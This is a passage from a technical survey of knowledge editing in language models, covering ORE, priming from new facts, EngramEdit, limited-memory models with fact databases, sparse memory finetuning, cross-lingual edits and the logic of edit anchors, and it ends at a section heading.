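Yu and colleagues propose to remove from each edit whatever sentences of the same pattern have in common. They collect hidden states from such sentences about other facts, find the main directions U that these states share, and subtract that part of the edit vector Δ:

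Δ′ = Δ − UUᵀΔ

ORE leaves the original weights alone and adjusts hidden states while the model runs. With 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, it reached 98.7% efficacy and 83.1% specificity, compared with 83.5% and 40.3% for the simpler method it extends. Both methods used the same frozen model, so the simpler one's extra errors came from how it wrote the facts. But ORE also has a gate that learns where in the text to intervene, so these scores don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the shared directions.

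### A keyword that turns up elsewhere

Ordinary training on a new fact can make a single word from that fact appear in a model's answers to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a text in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then also gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next.

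Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each contains one of twelve keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "ramen". The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain truths through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly jumbled words. The researchers inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, then tested the model on unrelated prompts about the same theme. They measured

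priming = average over test prompts t of P_after(keyword given t) / P_before(keyword given t)

A very unlikely word can become a hundred times likelier and still be unlikely, so a high ratio doesn't by itself mean that the answer changed. But the models also produced the keywords more often when they wrote freely. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries after a text about a colour.

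The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. The pattern can't be explained by rare words having more room to rise, because it appeared among the 110 texts for each keyword, which share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

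An earlier study with five invented facts only partly fits this. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a model on a text saying that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then used 79 for the speed at which mammals run and the distance they travel. A mundane text with the same keywords caused much less priming, as expected. A jumbled text also caused much less, which is unexpected because its keywords are hard to predict too. Facts that contradicted common knowledge also stayed in the model longest, for tens of thousands of training steps.

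In the later study, Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds descriptions to the text that lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. In the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. Because the rewriting raised the keyword's probability while keeping the content, the result also suggests that surprise helps cause priming as well as predicting it.

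The researchers found the second remedy by accident, when they discarded the largest 8% of weight changes. In PaLM 2, this lowered priming by a median of 96%, while the model retained the new text about as well as before and predicted Wikipedia text no worse. The same network can therefore hold the new statement with almost none of the side effect, and most of the priming came from the way ordinary training wrote the statement. The researchers don't know why the largest changes matter so much for priming. The share to discard may need to be chosen carefully, because discarding the largest 20% of changes in the 2024 experiments erased the new fact completely.

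### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Sometimes the answers that change share no obvious word or structure with the training text. Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as though it were in the nineteenth century. A bird's name doesn't logically imply the current year, but texts that use the old names mostly come from that period, and a model trained to predict text has learned which facts and attitudes tend to occur together. Training on the names may therefore make the model more likely to produce facts and attitudes from that period in general, instead of just changing a list of separate names.

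In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases automatically. They chose eight behaviours, one of which was answering like someone in the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but would induce the behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B when it was trained on them. They tested the trained models with prompts such as "what year is it?" and used another model to judge the answers. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still raised the behaviour above its normal rate when a stronger judge reassessed the answers.

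Most of these effects also appeared in other models. When the researchers trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the same data, 72% of the datasets induced the behaviour in all five. For the nineteenth-century behaviour, the figure was 85%. People found the effects hard to predict. In 63% of cases, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets named a behaviour that the data induced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

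The search selected datasets for their side effects, so the total is weak evidence of how often ordinary training data has them. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Most datasets also changed more than one behaviour.

This kind of change probably has little to do with many facts sharing the same weights. It appears across models, which suggests that it comes from the data and from associations that many models learn, although every run used the same training recipe, which could also contribute. An editing method that prevented interference between facts that share weights might not prevent it. A single edited triple seems unlikely to change the period a model's answers assume, but a long list of edits that all pointed to the same decade might.

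### Weak directions and the damage from many edits

Real applications would need many edits, and the harm from each can add up. Ren and colleagues explain this by the unequal use that a model makes of the directions in its hidden states. They collected the states that one MLP layer produced for n = 100,000 texts and found the principal directions, along which the states vary independently. Each direction k has a singular value σₖ, and the states typically vary along it by σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the hidden state by cₖ in that direction, its relative size is

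Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest was about 0.0000034. A shift of 0.001 is therefore less than 0.2% of the normal variation in the strongest direction, but more than 90,000 times the normal variation in the weakest. If later edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits, whereas with random pushes it would grow roughly with the square root of that number.

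The algebra is correct, but it does not show that weak directions matter. Later layers respond to the absolute size of a shift as well as its relative size, and a direction the model hardly uses may carry no information worth protecting. Ren and colleagues accept that a large Rₖ need not change any answer. In their data for a single ROME edit at layer 5, one direction out of 4,096 accounts for nearly all of the average Rₖ.

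After one edit, the average shift at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25 was 1.79, 2.64, 2.71 and 3.27 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike. These methods compute different changes, so they should not shift the model by exactly the same amounts, and part of the shift may be an artefact of the measurement.

The theory also fails to predict which methods collapse. For ROME and MEMIT, reliability fell as the typical Rₖ rose over a series of edits, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, indistinguishable from zero. Even the ROME and MEMIT correlations are weak evidence that a higher Rₖ lowers reliability, because both change as edits accumulate.

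The difference between the methods is clearer in the strongest directions. The researchers compared the ten strongest directions at layer 30 in the edited and original models, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. With ROME, the score was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits. Both methods started from the same model, so ROME's rapid drop in alignment comes mainly from the method, not from a limit on what the weights can hold.

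Ren and colleagues then compared the methods on the zsRE questions. They edited every fact in the dataset, one after another, and again judged freely written answers. The retrieval baseline, SCR, stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Control questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
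| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The control questions are an insensitive measure of these changes, because the unedited model answers only 14.3% of them correctly and a change from one wrong answer to another does not affect the score. Even so, the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers after editing with AlphaEdit.

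MEMIT's zeros are partly a result of writing one fact at a time. In their batch-editing study, Yu and colleagues measured MEMIT's specificity at 88.3% after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, well above what Fang and colleagues found with batches of 100. Larger batches may explain the difference, since they let MEMIT fit many new facts together instead of writing each over the last. The experiments may also differ in other ways.

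Making many edits can also destroy abilities that don't depend on the edited facts. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on mathematical problems by 2.7 points, but after 100 edits the model solved almost none. With AlphaEdit, its accuracy was nearly unchanged after 100 edits. SCR avoids this damage because it doesn't change the weights, but it slows every answer because the model has to search for relevant facts and read a longer prompt.

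## Models designed to keep facts as separate records

Keeping new facts as text outside the model, as SCR does, protects the weights, but the old facts remain in them. Several groups have designed models in which facts are meant to have separate records from the start, either outside the weights or in a part of the weights with known addresses. Changing a record should then change the fact. What else changes depends on which other answers use that record and whether the model can get the same information elsewhere.

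### Facts in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up instead of memorising them. Later papers call these limited memory language models. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio", the design is meant to keep the general knowledge that people are born on some date and in some place in the weights, and Napoleon's date and place of birth in a database.

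To prepare the training text, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a database lookup wherever a specific fact occurred in 1,000 documents. They used these documents to train a small Llama model to filter out poor lookups, such as ones the context didn't support. They then trained a second Llama model on the cleaned documents and used it to annotate the whole training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The lookups in that corpus became the database, which holds 54.6 million triples.

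Each lookup in the text gives an entity, a relation and the value that the database returns. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the loss leaves out the returned values:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every token xₜ outside the returned values

The model therefore learns to write a query for Napoleon's birthplace, but training does not reward it for supplying "Ajaccio" from memory. When the trained model writes a query, software finds the stored entity and relation closest to it in meaning and returns their value if the similarity is at least 0.6. The model then continues writing from that value.

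The table gives results for models with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model has to supply the missing word in a factual statement, and its answer counts as correct if that word appears anywhere in the first five words of the output.

| Training | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0 | 52.0 |
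| With lookups, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| With lookups, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |

With its database, the small model comes close to the FactScore of Llama-2-7B (34.0), which has about 18 times as many parameters. The last row helps show how much factual knowledge is still in the weights. Switching off the database lowers the small model's FactScore by 19 points, but the ordinary model, which trained on the same facts without masking, scores hardly better than the small model does without its database. At this size neither model seems to hold many biographical facts, so most of the drop reflects what the database adds. The gap of 13.5 points on T-REx is better evidence that masking keeps facts out of the weights. The model still completed 38.5% of the statements without its database. It could guess some from the wording and probably memorised others, since the annotator is unlikely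 to have marked every mention of every fact, and the model trains on unmarked mentions as usual. Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights.

They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After they removed the records for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never trained on them. The model's other scores stayed the same, whereas NPO, a strong method that makes a model forget through further training, lowered them. Replacing a value should be just as easy, but these experiments only removed records.

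### Records without a schema

Much of what people write doesn't fit into triples, so *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the format. Its annotators mark a span of text that states something specific, such as "Ajaccio", and write a question that the span answers. The model learns to produce a special marker before such a span. The model's hidden state at the marker serves as the query, so it never has to put the query into words. Each record contains a vector, taken from the hidden state at a marker in the training text, and the exact words that followed.

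As before, the loss leaves out the marked spans. A further term trains the hidden state fᵢ at a marker to resemble the hidden state qᵢ at the end of the matching question, and to differ from those for the other questions in the batch:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. The full objective also includes the same expression with f and q exchanged.

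A model of this kind with 360 million parameters answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. A version that used triples answered 5.6%, and an ordinary model answered 0.3%. Without its database, the first model fell to 0.7% on the same questions and to 27.4% on T-REx, where the ordinary model scored 46.3%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, the version trained on more web text made most of its errors by retrieving the wrong record.

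The free format makes retrieval more flexible, but a fact no longer has one record. The index has an entry for every marked span in the corpus, about 240 million for Wikipedia alone. If hundreds of articles mention that Paris is the capital of France, hundreds of records may return "Paris", and an editor who wants to change the capital has to find them all. The records also don't include their subject or relation, though each one leads back to its source document. This model passed the TOFU deletion test too, but invented authors are an easy case because no other document repeats the facts about them.

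### What survives when a record goes

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined how a deleted fact can survive in the triple-based model. They asked the model about each fact with the full database, then with the fact's record deleted, and then with the record deleted and retrieval switched off. A right answer without retrieval has to come from the weights. If the model is right after the deletion only when retrieval is on, the answer must have come from another record.

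The audit included 12,228 such comparisons, with six phrasings of the questions. It used the original database and 12 small ones about countries, politicians and sports, some of which Raeesi and Roed designed to make deletion difficult. Each deletion removed every record with the same subject, relation and object, including those under aliases.

| Database | Right before deletion | Right after deletion |
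|---|---|---|
| Original | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one record per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, facts stored under aliases | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar records that give other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with differently worded records that give the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. Nearly all the answers that survived deletion came from other records. For example, after (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.) was deleted, the query matched (Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.), and the model gave the same answer. In the hardest databases, the model still gave about two fifths of the answers it could originally give.

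Both figures depend on the set-up. When no record was similar enough to the query, the software returned the nearest one anyway, which gave deleted facts more chances to come back than the 0.6 threshold alone would have. The 0.11% probably understates what the weights hold. In Raeesi and Roed's example, a lookup with retrieval off returns "unknown", and a model trained to copy what the database returns may repeat that instead of answering from its weights. Feldman and colleagues blocked the lookup markers, which forced their model to answer in plain text, and it still completed 27% of the T-REx statements. T-REx is a more lenient test, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

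The surviving record about the seat of government is a separate item in the database, but it arguably states the same fact as the deleted record. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every record whose vector is close to the deleted record's vector. That would catch more rewordings, but it could also remove nearby records that are true, such as the one stating that the largest city in the United States is New York. A database keeps records separate, but someone still has to decide which records state the same fact.

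### Tables addressed by short runs of tokens

DeepSeek's Engram design stores the records inside the model, in a large table of learned vectors. According to *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), the model takes the last few tokens at each position and applies a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule that turns any run of tokens into the number of a table entry. The same run always leads to the same entries, and unrelated runs occasionally share one. Li's small models use the last two and the last three tokens, with eight hash functions for each, so every position reads 16 entries.

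A gate then decides how much of what the model has read to use:

α = σ( RMS(h)·RMS(W_K e) / √d )

Here e holds the entries, h is the current hidden state, d is its length, W_K is a learned matrix, RMS rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model adds αW_V e to the hidden state, where W_V is another learned matrix. The gate α lets the model ignore an entry that doesn't suit the context. Because the address depends only on the text, an editor can tell, before running the model, which entries it will read for a given question.

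In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited facts in a table of this type in LongCat-Flash-Lite. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the table. It looks up runs of two, three and four tokens in the table and averages the results with the token's ordinary vector before the first layer, without using a gate.

EngramEdit begins much as ROME does, by searching for a change to the vector at the last token of the subject's name that produces the new answer. The same change has to work for the original prompt and for up to four rewordings that the model generates. The method then divides this change among the table entries that the different wordings read, by minimising

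‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which wording uses which runs of tokens, B lists the change each wording needs, and U contains the change uⱼ for each run. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common runs, since unrelated text is more likely to contain them. EngramEdit solves this problem for a batch of edits at once. It stores the results in a list indexed by the exact tokens, so two edits can't collide through the hash.

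These are the results on CounterFact after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit changes ordinary MLP weights and, like AlphaEdit, uses protected directions.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning of MLP weights | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the subject's table entries | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
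| The same, with the rewordings | 99.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Simple fine-tuning of the right table entries preserves neighbouring facts as well as EngramEdit does, so most of the protection comes from the addressing. EngramEdit's main advantage is that the new fact carries over to other wordings.

An edit can also be undone without undoing the others. For each edited fact, Cai and colleagues switched off the table entries that the edit had changed, fewer than five on average. Of 5,850 prompts that had produced the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. Switching off the same number of entries from other edits affected none of the prompts. This is close to functional discreteness, at least for facts that an editor has added.

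The exceptions occur where edits share entries. When Cai and colleagues continued to 5,000 edits, 433 of the edited facts shared at least one run of tokens with another edited fact. Those 433 facts accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits.

Results on zsRE are less favourable. After 2,000 edits, the model got wrong about 13% of the control questions it had previously answered correctly. With MoEEdit the figure was about 6%, although fewer of its edits succeeded. Most correct answers survived, as Cai and colleagues emphasise, but on this measure the separate entries protected unrelated facts less well than an edit to shared MLP weights. This may be because some control questions contain edited runs of tokens. In the CounterFact experiment, 92% of newly wrong answers about neighbouring subjects came from prompts that contained one.

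### What addressing by wording costs

An entry belongs to a run of tokens, and a fact can be reached through many different runs. How much this matters depends partly on the name's length. If "Eiffel Tower" has four tokens, even the longest run ending at its last token lies inside the name, so the model reads the same entries there in any sentence that uses the name. With a one-token name such as "Alex", the runs include the words before it, so "of Alex" and "is Alex" have different entries. This is why EngramEdit needs rewordings. Without them, its generalization score fell from 97% to 75%. With them, the model read none of the entries changed for a fact on only 2% of the test paraphrases, but those paraphrases produced half of the failures.

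Aliases are harder to handle. EngramEdit's rewordings mostly vary the words before the subject's name, so an edit made under "Prince" would probably not affect a question about "Prince Roger Nelson". In ordinary models, an edit usually carries over to the subject's other names, as the high alias scores on RippleEdits showed, presumably because early layers connect the names before the edited weights are applied. A table placed before the first layer can't benefit from that, so someone has to write the fact under each name.

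The model also uses the entries at a subject's name for everything else it generates about that subject. The Eiffel Tower's height and location share these entries, just as they share a key in ROME. EngramEdit's 85% specificity score doesn't show whether it damages those other facts as much as ROME does.

Li avoids some of this by using the end of a prompt, which includes the relation, as the fact's address. A typical address is "My favorite spice is", because the method is meant to store personal facts for many users of one model. In a test with 16 facts, writing each one left the hidden states at all other positions in the sentence unchanged. The table entries raised the model's loss on unrelated text by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per byte, while training a LoRA on a user's facts more than tripled it. Other text is unaffected only if it doesn't contain the trigger words, so if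 a character in a story says "My favorite spice is", the model reads the user's entry there too.

Wording matters even more with such addresses, because a paraphrase like "I love the spice" makes the model read different entries. When Li stored every fact under several anticipated phrasings, the model answered 96.9% of 64 reworded prompts correctly, compared with 75% for the best system that retrieved facts as text. But the editor has to think of these phrasings beforehand, which isn't necessary with text retrieval.

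Recall also declined as more facts were added to one user's table. With 1,000 facts, the right answer ranked first only 35% of the time, even though less than 1% of the table was in use. Recall stayed above 98% when facts were written independently, each with its own private entries. Li attributes the decline to interference between entries that the method optimises together in a limited number of steps. Shared entries may also contribute, since two prompts that end in the same two tokens share half their entries.

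The biggest drawback of this design is weaker reasoning across facts. Li stored 63 pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked two-hop questions that required both, such as where the doctor works. The model recalled the individual facts 99.2% of the time. It answered 90.6% of the two-hop questions when their last words matched the address of the second fact, and 12.9% when they did not. The question never contains the name "Patel", so it does not prompt the model to read the entry stored under that name. Edits to the second fact of a two-hop question fail in ordinary models for a similar reason.

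Writing out the steps supplies the missing name. On MQuAKE's two-hop questions, the model edited with EngramEdit got 9.5% right when answering directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. On four-hop questions, the scores were 5.5% and 15.1%. With written steps, the best competing method scored 12.6% on two-hop questions and 9.7% on four-hop questions. Some of these correct answers may only repeat edited objects, a known weakness of MQuAKE, but that wouldn't explain why written steps help EngramEdit so much and don't help several other methods at all.

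Li tried another remedy, training a single shared LoRA on other people's facts to teach the general skill of answering indirect questions. Combined with the user's table, it answered 41% of these questions, compared with 7% for a LoRA trained on the user's own facts. The shared LoRA raised the loss on unrelated text, but much less than the personal ones did. A model that stores facts separately therefore still needs shared weights trained to use them.

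The two Engram studies report different results for edits made early in the network. Li found that facts written into an early layer's table were recalled only about a quarter of the time, and concluded that later layers change what an early entry adds. Cai and colleagues write their changes before the first layer and succeed in over 99% of cases, so an early position doesn't by itself prevent a successful edit. The difference may come from the search for the new value, since EngramEdit optimises the value's effect through the entire network, and using a much larger model may help.

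### Slots selected by content

A memory layer also contains a large table, but the model selects entries by comparing its hidden state with learned keys, so two phrasings with similar hidden states can retrieve the same entries. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million entries. For each token, each of four heads selects the 32 entries whose keys match best and returns a weighted sum of their values.

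Training all the slots that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore ranks the slots by a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × log[ (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ]

Here c(i) counts how often the current batch uses slot i, and n(i) counts how many of N = 1,000 batches of ordinary text use it. A slot scores highly if the new fact uses it often and other text rarely does. Training then changes only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots. The matrix C has a similar purpose in ROME.

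Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each in many paraphrases, and measured forgetting by the drop in its F1 score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, though the model learned the new facts about equally well with each method. The sparse method used a different optimiser, which helped it, but the researchers report that it still forgot less than the others when all three used the same one.

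Lin and colleagues looked for slots that recur in every paraphrase of a fact and in the question about it. They found that a typical fact involves 100 to 500 slots, so a slot is not a record of a single fact. The fact that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban involved 477, but training just 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly, so an editor evidently doesn't have to change every slot involved. The 11% is an average over unrelated questions, so it doesn't show whether other facts about the same swimmer survived. The experiment also added facts instead of replacing ones the model already held, so there was no old answer to conflict with the new one.

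Researchers may be able to add such a memory to an existing model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced MLP layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B with memory layers. This damaged the model, but further training restored it. They report that sparse updates then caused less forgetting than fine-tuning the dense weights. They also tried a second rule for choosing which slots to update, and which of the two rules caused less forgetting depended on the training data.

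### A whole layer at a time

None of these designs is necessary if an editor can rebuild the entire memory. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights of an MLP layer directly from a list of keys and the values they should return. In a one-layer transformer, they replaced the MLP that held the old facts with one built for the revised list. The model then gave the new facts accurately without further training, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. When the revision changed 10% of the facts, replacing the MLP achieved roughly twice the editing score of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

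As the theory of fact-storing MLPs suggests, the new layer can have different weights throughout, even though nine tenths of its facts are the same. In the experiment, the attention layer could also use the new MLP, so it had not become dependent on the old one.

This method is far from usable on large language models. Dugan and colleagues had a complete list of the facts in the layer, with their keys and values, and nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text. Recalling one fact in a large model also usually involves several layers, and the MLPs in those layers process grammar and much else besides facts. A replacement built only from a list of facts would lose those other functions. ROME and AlphaEdit have to work without such a list, which explains part of the difference in scores.

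## Choosing the unit in which an edit is stated

An edit instruction has to specify what should change and what should stay the same, so an editor has to decide what counts as one fact before changing any weights.

### One transfer, many changes

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented example in which the footballer Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. As a triple, the edit is (Lionel Messi, member of, Inter Milan). The transfer also changes his league, which becomes Serie A, and where he works. Inter Miami loses its captain, and because nobody has named a successor, the right answer to "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" becomes "unknown".

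How many facts changed depends on how someone chose to write them down. When Messi changed clubs, his new league followed from his new club and that club's league. A database that stores only each player's club and each club's league needs one change, while a database that also lists each player's league needs two.

Dates add a further difficulty, since the transfer doesn't make it false that Messi played for Inter Miami in 2024. Wikidata can keep both statements, with an end date on the old one and a start date on the new one, but an edit that replaces the object can't keep both. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) built edits in *AKEW* from dated Wikidata statements by pairing the latest object with the one that held in April 2021. For the British head of government, the edit replaces Boris Johnson, whose term ended on 6 September 2022, with Rishi Sunak, whose term began on 25 October. It omits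 Liz Truss, who was prime minister for the seven weeks in between.

"Leo Messi" always refers to the same person, so a question that uses that name is about the same fact, but "Inter Miami's captain" refers to Messi only until the transfer. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines aliases, reversed relations and reasoning from the changed fact into one "portability" score. This mixes restatements of the edited fact with what may be further facts. On RippleEdits, models handled aliases far better than logical consequences.

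An edit that moves Messi from Inter Miami to Inter Milan replaces the answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" Stated in the reverse direction, the same edit changes two lists, adding his name to Inter Milan's players and removing it from Inter Miami's. "Messi plays for Inter Milan" and "Inter Milan's players include Messi" state the same fact, but a left-to-right model can learn one without the other.

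### The same fact in another language

A translation seems to be the clearest case of one fact stated in different words. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) requires that, after an edit in one language, the model answer the translated question with the translated answer and keep its answers to unrelated questions in the second language unchanged.

Edits often fail this test. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* reports efficacy on CounterFact after English-only edits to Llama-3.1-8B.

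| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |

ROME's scores are hard to interpret because it did worse in English, the language of the edit, than in German. AlphaEdit's scores of 54% to 59% are clearer. Guessing would score about 50%, so they are compatible with almost no transfer.

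Part of the explanation is that the name has a different key in each language. The researchers measured how much of an English edit reaches the key for the translated name. This is the leak fraction p, but here the editor wants it to be high. At the layer where they applied ROME, it was 21% for German, 9% for Chinese, 2.5% for Hindi and 1.5% for Urdu. German probably benefits from sharing an alphabet with English and spelling many names the same way.

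The correction itself also differs. Let r₁ be the correction that the English edit writes, and r₂ the one that an edit in the other language would write. If α is the fraction that reaches the translated name, the relative error is

‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

Here γr₁ is the part of r₂ that lies along r₁, and r₂⊥ is the part perpendicular to r₁. For German, the two terms on the right are about 0.07 and 0.83, so most of the error comes from the direction of the correction. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact reduced the mismatch in direction only slightly.

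A large error doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because many different corrections might produce the same word. The error's correlation with the loss from editing in English instead of the other language was only 0.11 to 0.22. Better access to the key didn't reliably help either. When the researchers trained the model to give translated names similar hidden states, α rose to between 0.52 and 0.86. ROME's efficacy improved in Urdu and Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell by 11 points in German.

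Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested both directions in *CLM-Bench* with 1,010 items that they wrote in Chinese and then matched with English versions. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and measured how many tokens of the new answers the model predicted correctly.

| Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
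| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% probably isn't evidence of partial transfer. PMET, whose edits seem to have had almost no effect on this model, scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited in. Those are probably close to the unedited model's scores, which would mean that edits in either language barely transferred to the other. Hu and colleagues also show that a model can be edited to give a different new answer in each language. The weight changes for the two languages were nearly at right angles, and the weight change from an edit made in both was almost exactly their sum.

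These methods can change the English version of a fact without changing the Chinese one, so the two count as separate facts if being separate means that one can change without the other. This could happen even if the model stores only one copy, because the methods attach a new answer to the tokens of a name, and a name in Chinese characters has different tokens. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* cites work by Fierro and colleagues in which representations of subjects and relations appeared largely transferable between languages. However the model stores the fact, an editor can't assume that an edit stated in one language covers the others.

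### What a bare triple leaves open

The triple is the most precise of the proposed units. It gives one question, one old answer and one new answer, and a program can score the result. It doesn't specify what else must be true after the edit. When Messi's club is edited, the strict definition of De Cao and colleagues requires the model to keep "Major League Soccer" as his league, while their looser one allows that answer to change.

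Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that this gap can make the task incoherent. They treat a model's knowledge as a set K of propositions and write B(K) for everything that follows logically from K. Each edit E needs a "deduction anchor" A, the part of the old knowledge that the editor assumes will stay true. Editing then has two steps:

K_D = every p in K whose denial is in B(A ∪ E)

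K′ = B((K without K_D) ∪ E)

The first step finds the old beliefs that conflict with the anchor and the edit. The second step removes them, adds the edit and draws every conclusion.

Suppose K contains "Messi plays in Major League Soccer" and "Inter Milan plays in Serie A", and the edit is "Messi plays for Inter Milan". If players always play in their club's league, and a club has only one league, the two old beliefs can't both be true after the edit. But the edit alone contradicts neither of them, so with an empty anchor both stay in K, and K′ contains a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so K′ contains every proposition, including that Messi is a goalkeeper. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion, and they say most work on editing uses an empty anchor.

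The opposite choice is to keep every old belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict. Liu and colleagues say this also leads to an explosion, but their formulas give a different result. The anchor now conflicts with the edit, so together they imply the denial of every old belief. The first step then marks all of K for removal, leaving only the edit and its consequences, which is no more useful than an explosion. A workable anchor has to drop one of the two beliefs about leagues. The triple doesn't determine which one, but the word "transfer" does, because a player who transfers may change leagues while the clubs stay where they are.

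The argument assumes that knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that a model already believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Liu and colleagues accept that this may be only approximately true of language models. Models fall far short of this, since they often fail to chain or reverse facts they can recall. A model can therefore answer "Inter Milan" to one question and "Major League Soccer" to another without also asserting every other claim. The theorem is better read as a result about the task, namely that no consistent reasoner could replace one triple and keep every other belief.

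Liu and colleagues predict that conflicting knowledge should make a model less certain, because two incompatible answers to one question can't both have a probability above one half. They told models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The probability of the top answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better. But they put the statement in the prompt rather than editing the weights. The statement also creates no contradiction, since cities on either side of a border can be close together.

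### Events

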